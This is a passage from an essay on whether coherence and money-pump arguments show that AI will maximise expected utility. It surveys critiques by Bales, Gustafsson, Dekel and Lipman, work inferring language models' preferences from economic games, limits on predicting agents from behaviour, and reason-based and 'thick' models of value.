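Bales examines the whole argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI roughly as capable as people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. He divides the argument into three premises and rejects all of them.

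1. Money pumps can justify each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. Artificial general intelligence will not be open to money pumps.
3. Knowing that it maximises expected utility would help us predict what it does.

The first premise fails for continuity. Suppose an agent would never accept any risk of a particular disaster, however small, in exchange for some benefit. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of the disaster, and the same amount to remove a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. This isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish. Bales partly disagrees with Thornley about completeness, and suspects that the money pump succeeds if the aim is only to model how a system behaves.

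Against the second premise, Bales points out that company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles.

| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Two members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Presumably few people exploit this cycle, or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the losses. Exploiters would have to know an agent's preferences and be able to offer it the right trades. Fraud, threats or better information would often be easier to use, and all of them also work on expected utility maximisers.

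Removing every inconsistency also takes computation and effort that an AI could use for something else, such as understanding the stock market better. An AI might also not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could build a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would see as paying for a worse outcome. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, but perhaps not very far, and mainly in situations that they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a real danger.

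The third premise fails for the same reason that the robot with the wiggling arm counts as a maximiser. Without some limits on the utilities and probabilities, the model can fit any behaviour, so we could predict nothing from it even if someone repaired the first two premises. Bales doubts that any single model will be enough, and suggests that whether an AI fits this exact formalism may matter less than what sort of goals it is likely to have.

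### Limits on what an outcome may include

John Broome sets limits by arguing that rationality sometimes requires indifference. We may treat two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson applies a similar principle to someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This person might say that staying at home is a different outcome when the alternative is mountaineering than when it is visiting Rome. Gustafsson thinks the difference in alternatives is not enough by itself to distinguish the two outcomes, but that cowardice might be, since staying at home is cowardly only when the person does it to avoid the mountains.

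The pizza customer passes this test, because amusement is a reasonable thing to spend a cent on. He would fail if his only explanation was that he prefers pineapple in even-numbered minutes and mushroom in odd-numbered ones. The robot is harder to judge. If rationality requires indifference about arm movements, all of its histories are equally good, so it maximises expected utility whatever it does, including wiggling. It may not care about anything, and we can accuse it of irrationality only if wiggling makes it lose something it cares about.

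Setting this limit also requires a view about which desires are reasonable, which Yudkowsky hoped to do without. People disagree about this even in simple cases. Many people find it reasonable for the mother with the treat to care about what could have happened to the other child. The academic who hates paying for a contract she could have kept for nothing also cares about what could have happened, but Gustafsson argues that this is irrational. Anyone who agrees with both judgements needs to explain the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a framework by Dietrich and List that would at least make such disagreements explicit. It represents preferences as depending on the properties that an agent perceives in each option, so theorists can list the properties they accept as reasons.

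We can avoid judging anyone's desires by looking for the explanation that best balances fit and simplicity. Suppose the pizza customer makes twenty swaps. We can explain them all by assuming that the amusement he gets from each swap is worth more than a cent to him. If we assume instead that his tastes keep changing, we need twenty separate assumptions and still can't predict whether he will pay for a twenty-first swap. The first explanation also predicts that he will stop paying if the kitchen starts passing pizzas through a hatch, so that nobody has to run.

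A utility function that rewards wiggling describes the robot simply, but the rule "always wiggle" is simpler because it doesn't involve beliefs or maximisation. The robot's behaviour gives us no reason to add them.

A participant in an online debate about these arguments suggested that goals and beliefs are worth attributing to people who meet an unusual situation and have time to think, because simple goals and beliefs then predict their behaviour better than simple rules do. Suppose a commuter has caught the 8:05 bus every weekday for a year. "She catches the 8:05 bus" and "she wants to be at work by nine and believes that the bus will get her there" fit her behaviour equally well. But if she hears on the radio that the road has flooded, the rule predicts that she will wait at the bus stop, while the goal predicts that she will look for a train.

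We could test the robot in the same way by strapping down its arm. An agent that wanted to wiggle would try to undo the strap, and might look for a spare battery before its own ran out. If the motor only strains against the strap, we learn that the utility function described only the robot's past movements. Similarly, if the pizza customer enjoys making waiters run, he might also send back his soup.

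The participant's opponent replied that we can already make these predictions with everyday talk about goals and beliefs, so it is unclear what a utility function adds. He compared utility theory to behaviourism, which was more formal than ordinary psychology but less accurate. His objection is fair in the commuter's case, where nobody needs numbers, but we do need them when goals compete under uncertainty. Suppose a train will certainly make her ten minutes late, while a taxi will probably get her there on time but has a one in five chance of making her an hour late. We can't predict which she will take just from knowing that she wants to be punctual. The participant did not claim that money pumps show that capable agents will have *simple* utility functions, and was unsure whether anyone could adapt the arguments to show this.

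The philosopher Francesco Guala accepts that every agent fits the theory. He sees it as a principle for organising our descriptions of what people believe and want, not as a test they can pass or fail. On this view, we would ask what the pizza customer is getting for his money rather than use a money pump to show that he is irrational. He must be getting at least a cent's worth of something from each swap, and we may be able to work out what it is from his other choices. We can give the robot a utility function too, but it has only one kind of behaviour, so there is very little to organise.

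But we can't use an organising principle to warn anyone. The academic might be glad to hear that her preferences will cost her $20 every time she meets the dean, but on this view we can only describe what she appears to be paying for. Guala's approach also has to appeal partly to simplicity. Everything the customer did fits both a taste for watching waiters run and twenty changes of taste in one evening, so we need a reason to choose the first description.

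## What is gained and lost by reducing an agent to its preferences

A utility function is useful even if, as Guala holds, it only organises our descriptions of behaviour. It separates the agent's beliefs from its desires when we explain a choice, so we can ask how the choice would change if only the beliefs or only the desires changed.

Suppose two growers both leave their fields empty. Planting would gain 100 if the soil suits the crop and lose 60 if it doesn't. The first grower values money in proportion to its amount but thinks there is only a 30% chance that the soil is suitable, so planting is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12. The second thinks the chance is 50% but is cautious, and would want a chance of at least 60% before planting. A soil survey then convinces both that the chance is 55%. Planting is now worth 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 60 = 28 to the first grower, who plants, but the second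 still doesn't. Someone who knew only that both fields were empty could not have predicted that the growers would respond differently to the survey.

Savage's bets measure a grower's belief by holding the values fixed. To find an exact probability, we can offer a choice between a prize if the soil suits the crop and the same prize with a known chance c. If p is the grower's probability that the soil suits, the grower is indifferent when

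p · u(prize) + (1 − p) · u(nothing) = c · u(prize) + (1 − c) · u(nothing),

which is true only when p equals c, however much the grower likes the prize. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries hold beliefs fixed instead and measure the utilities. The bets also rely on Savage's convention that a prize is worth the same whatever the soil is like.

### Cutting a large problem into small ones

Backward induction can break a large problem into small ones because expected utility obeys the sure-thing principle. Suppose the spring is equally likely to be wet or dry. In a wet spring, the grower can plant a safe crop that pays 40 or a risky one that is equally likely to pay 100 or nothing. In a dry spring nothing grows, and the grower lives on other income. A grower who maximises expected utility and values money in proportion to its amount will plant the risky crop if the spring is wet, because its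 expected payoff is 50. The income in a dry spring adds the same amount to the expected utility of both plans, so the grower can choose between them without knowing it.

A grower who follows Buchak's theory can't take this shortcut. For example, the grower might value a gamble by starting with its worst payoff and adding each increase to the next higher payoff, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting at least that higher payoff.

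| Income in a dry spring | Safe crop if wet | Risky crop if wet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5² × 40 = 10 | 0.25² × 100 = 6.25 |
| 100 | 40 + 0.5² × 60 = 55 | 0.75² × 100 = 56.25 |

The best crop to plant in a wet spring now depends on what the grower would have earned in a dry one. If they consider the wet spring by itself, the safe crop is worth 40 and the risky one 0.5² × 100 = 25, so they will plant the safe crop even when the better plan includes the risky one. A grower who foresees this might pay to be bound to the risky crop, just as the person with Allais preferences in tree B would pay to be bound to the gamble.

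In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) objects that people who violate the principle can adopt a strategy that another available strategy beats in every state. Buchak replies that such people can still be rational. But she grants that her critics have identified some drawbacks of her theory, including one Briggs points out, the loss of a tool for simplifying decisions. Without that tool, someone with many plans to compare has a harder task, whether or not they are rational.

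If outcomes are described in detail, an expected utility maximiser may also be unable to evaluate each possible result separately. The mother with one treat cares who would have won on tails, so she can't evaluate the result on heads without considering tails.

### A model judged by its use

Few people calculate expected utilities, and Allais found that many do not choose as if they did. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, argue that this is not enough to reject expected utility theory. They think its purpose in economics is to predict choices and help us understand them. A completely accurate model would have to be as complicated as the world, and would be about as useful as a map on a scale of one inch to one inch. Every useful model leaves things out, so almost every model makes some false predictions.

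Dekel and Lipman therefore ask whether a false prediction comes from a simplification that the explanation depends on. Suppose a man buys insurance. If we say that he dislikes risk, we can also predict something about his investments, whereas we can't predict anything else he will do if we say only that he likes insurance policies. The simplest version of the risk explanation assumes that he cares only about money. That is surely false, but the reason a dislike of risk leads people to insure their houses doesn't depend on it. By the same standard, we can't use a model with such simple outcomes for the mother's coin toss, because it leaves out what we want to explain.

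Building a model can also show that an intuition was wrong. Dekel and Lipman quote the economist Paul Krugman, who built a small model to prove something he believed and was shocked when it gave the opposite answer. They also argue that accurate predictions are not enough. If a black box predicted every choice perfectly, but with no explanation of how, someone designing an auction would have to try every possible design in it, whereas even a rough understanding of what bidders want would narrow the search.

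Jessica similarly defends using the theory to evaluate decisions. Anyone who calls a decision good or bad assumes some aim, and writing that aim as a utility function lets others see and challenge it. She and her colleagues noticed that many papers on how people decide with help from AI judge the quality of decisions without clearly defining the aim.

One reader had worked on a schedule for salmon fishing in British Columbia. At a meeting, someone called the reader's model worthless because nobody could measure the salmon populations it used as inputs. The reader agreed about the measurements but thought that anyone managing the fishery without a model would be guessing even more. Another reader replied that a model with very noisy data may be little better than a vague guess and can make people overconfident. Writing down the assumptions makes them easier to dispute, but it doesn't improve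 the population estimates.

### Inferring preferences from play

If separating what an agent wants from how it decides is useful, it should help us predict what the agent will do in a new situation. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this on three language models (versions of Gemma, Muse and Qwen). Each model played three games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule it knew. In one game the players contributed to a shared fund, in another they contributed to prevent a loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out. The players' choices also helped or harmed the environment.

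Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas, such as one that cares only about its own payoff and another that cares only about the environment, and also ran the models without a persona. They used 500 scenarios for each game. Apart from a scaling factor, their utility function was

U = m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − q · |X − Y| + e · E,

where X is the model's own payoff, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner.

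A separate part of their model described how a player turns these values into a choice. It covered how far ahead the player plans, how much it discounts later rounds, how reliably it picks the option it values most, and whether it tends to repeat its earlier choices or sometimes chooses at random.

The shared fund shows why this second part matters. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to that player and 0.8 to the other. There are two rounds, and the partner copies the player's previous contribution. Contributing a token in the first round costs the player 0.4 but brings 0.8 in the second. Both players end up 0.4 richer, so the gap between them stays the same. If a player contributes nothing and we assume that it plans perfectly, selfishness can't explain its choice. If contributions harm the environment, we might conclude that the player is an environmentalist, when it only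 failed to look one round ahead.

Abels and colleagues predicted choices in new scenarios less well on most measures when they assumed perfect planning and almost error-free choice than when they estimated preferences and planning together. Their predictions were also worse when they assumed that each model had exactly the preferences in its instructions. The inferred weights broadly matched the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games, but the exact values varied. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.99 in the loss-prevention game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

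The models also took fifteen tests of the kind economists use to measure preferences directly. Without a persona, they gave the other person's payoff about as much weight as their own in these tests, but almost none in the games. Their choices in one game were a better guide to their choices in another than the tests were. The fitted preference model usually predicted a player's choices in a different game at least as accurately as someone who knew the player's instructions and assumed perfect play. This is good evidence that the inferred preferences are more than a summary of past choices, although the games were short and the partners followed known rules.

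Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish a unique division between preferences and mistakes. No method can without some limit on the mistakes, because someone who always picks the best option according to a utility function u behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst according to −u. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, report that even favoring simple explanations doesn't settle which description is right. They suggest assuming that people make the kinds of mistakes that save time and effort, such as failing to look ahead, rather than carefully finding the worst option every time.

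### What behaviour leaves open

Even if we know an agent's utility function, its past behaviour may not tell us what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise the number of patients who recover. It knows exactly how well each treatment works for its present patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two in five of the present patients have that blood pressure naturally.

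| Patients | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Natural blood pressure at that level | 1 in 2 | 2 in 2 |
| Other patients, without the second drug | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Everyone on the second drug, if the AI has one causal model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Everyone on the second drug, if it has another | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

Both causal models fit all the observations, because they differ only about how the other three in five patients would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure. The AI will choose treatment B if it has the first model and treatment A if it has the second. We can't tell from its past behaviour which model it has, so we can't rule out either choice.

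Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in a new environment of this kind. Ruling out a choice is easier if the new conditions were already common in the old environment, or if the observer has seen the agent succeed in several environments. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

Abels and colleagues had an easier problem in one respect. They had told the models the rules of each new game, so they didn't have to guess what a player believed would happen after each act. Dividing an agent into beliefs and preferences therefore helps us predict its behaviour only if we can learn both.

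### The reasons behind a ranking

A ranking also leaves out why the agent ranks things as it does. Suppose two growers each keep a hedge they could remove to plant more wheat. One keeps it for the birds and the other for a subsidy. If the subsidy ends, only the second will remove the hedge.

A more detailed ranking can distinguish these growers, since only one of them ranks "hedge without subsidy" above "wheat". But it records the two preferences as separate facts, whereas the reason for the first explains the second. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, build reasons into the model. An agent's preferences depend on which reasons motivate it and on a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of reasons. In symbols, if M is the set of reasons that motivate the agent and R(x) is the set of reasons in favour of option x, then

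x is at least as good as y if and only if M ∩ R(x) weighs at least as much as M ∩ R(y).

Suppose a grower can plant wheat, which provides income, or keep an unsubsidised hedge, which provides a home for birds. Birds outweigh income, and income outweighs having neither. A grower who cares only about income compares income with nothing and removes the hedge. If the grower later comes to care about birds too, they compare income with birds and keep the hedge. The grower's preference has reversed, but the weighing relation is the same. In an ordinary model, we could only replace one ranking with another or include the change in what the grower cares about in the outcomes.

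Reasons can also concern the situation in which someone chooses. Suppose a polite guest who is offered a small and a medium slice of cake takes the small one, but takes the medium one if there is also a large slice. No ranking of slices by size fits both choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, allow properties of the context to matter as well as properties of the options. The guest's rule could be to take as much cake as possible without taking the largest slice on the plate. This rule predicts that the guest will take the large slice if the host adds an even larger one.

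The prediction depends on settling in advance which properties matter. If we can add a new property after every surprising choice, the model can fit any choices, just as a utility function with unlimited outcomes can. *Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List, 2014) addresses this by working out what reason-based explanations imply for an agent's choices.

### Values without a common scale

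Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preference is a "thin" concept. A preference shows that someone considers one thing better than another, or is disposed to choose it, but not what makes it better. Concepts such as honesty, beauty and health are "thick" because they describe something as well as evaluating it. To judge whether an act is helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the act made it easier. A utility function can include a number for helpfulness, but someone has to make this judgment to obtain the number.

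Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. People *evaluate* the options by each value separately, *commensurate* the values by comparing them as far as they can, and then *decide*. Their example is someone who can stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

Suppose, for illustration, that this person scores each option for freedom and security.

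| Option | Freedom | Security | Total, with weight w on freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 9 | 3 | 3 + 6w |
| Move to the secure country | 2 | 8 | 8 − 6w |
| Move to a third country | 10 | 4 | 4 + 6w |

A utility function of this form needs an exact value of w, and staying is better than moving to the secure country if w is above 5/12 (about 0.42). But the person may be able to say only that w is between 0.3 and 0.6. They then have no preference between staying and moving to the secure country, but they aren't indifferent either, much like Thornley's person with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. They can still rule out staying if the third country will take them, since moving there is better than staying in both respects.

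This model represents a hard choice more faithfully, but makes fewer predictions. If only the first two options are available, it doesn't predict which one the person will choose. A utility function with w = 0.5 predicts that they will stay, so if they left, that would be evidence against that function. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people do have incomplete preferences, so the more definite prediction may assume a preference that the person doesn't have.

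Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recognise that a model can be too expressive to use. A list of someone's preferences between all possible histories of the universe could include almost anything they care about, but it would be enormous and wouldn't help with any comparison it left out. Even a short utility function can be impractical. Someone might prefer road networks on which a salesman can visit every town within a certain budget, but be unable to work out which large networks meet this condition. The researchers therefore want alternatives to stay compact, as rewards and utility functions usually are in practice.

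### Norms and the origins of preferences

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend this criticism to institutions as well as AI systems. They argue, among other things, that preferences mix people's values with everything else that affects their choices. Someone who puts a career before their family may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure, and someone who scrolls through social media for hours may be enjoying it or addicted. An observer who infers preferences from choices will infer the same preference either way.

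Some economists deal with this by ignoring choices made under conditions such as addiction, or by correcting preferences for mistakes. Edelman and colleagues reply that we then need to know which conditions distort a choice, and we can't learn that from a ranking. Carroll and colleagues found the same difficulty with Bob, whose later approval of conspiracy theories didn't show how he had come to believe them.

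Another complaint concerns norms and social roles. Suppose someone greets people by bowing, in a country where this shows respect. If we represent this by giving bowing a positive utility, we would expect them to keep bowing after moving to a country where people show respect by shaking hands. We could instead give utility to "showing respect", but this solves the problem only if we can say what counts as respect in each place. People may also ask what someone in their position ought to do, or what would happen if everyone did the same, rather than which result they would like best.

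One of Jessica's readers accepted that an AI with a suitable utility function would often make better decisions than people, but still wanted people to make some of the decisions in which somebody loses, such as who should stop receiving help with health insurance. The reader wanted those who decide to feel responsible for the consequences. A ranking of insurance schemes leaves out this responsibility unless it also covers who chooses the scheme.

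Edelman and colleagues think writing values down in ordinary language is not enough. An AI told to "be helpful" might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse to, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and could defend any of these as helpful. They propose *thick models of value*, which limit what can count as a value or norm and how values can support one another. A model might exclude aims, such as wealth, that matter only as a means to something else. It might require a norm to be part of a community's actual practice, or to serve a purpose such as cooperation. It might also describe what makes one value an improvement on another. For example, respect for the person one is talking to could explain when honesty should come before tact.

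The most developed example they describe is a study by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed the participants about what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some first gave an answer such as "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection thought the response should help her consult mentors with more life experience and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one such value to another would become wiser in that situation. Klingefjord and colleagues combined these judgements into a "moral graph" and used it to identify the values people considered wisest.

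A moral graph records which values people think improve on others, and in what circumstances, while a utility function gives only the ranking. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process of building the graph and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That level of agreement is impressive for such a divisive question, but it doesn't show that the graph predicts what people will do, or that an AI guided by it would behave well in other cases.

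Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, whereas expected utility theory with outcomes in money is precise enough that Allais could find choices that contradict it. Thick models also require more decisions before anyone can use them. They are meant to leave people free to disagree about what is valuable, but someone still has to decide whether an answer expresses a value or is only a slogan. A participant who believes that the Bible settles the matter might not agree that advice to consult a mentor expresses the same conviction.
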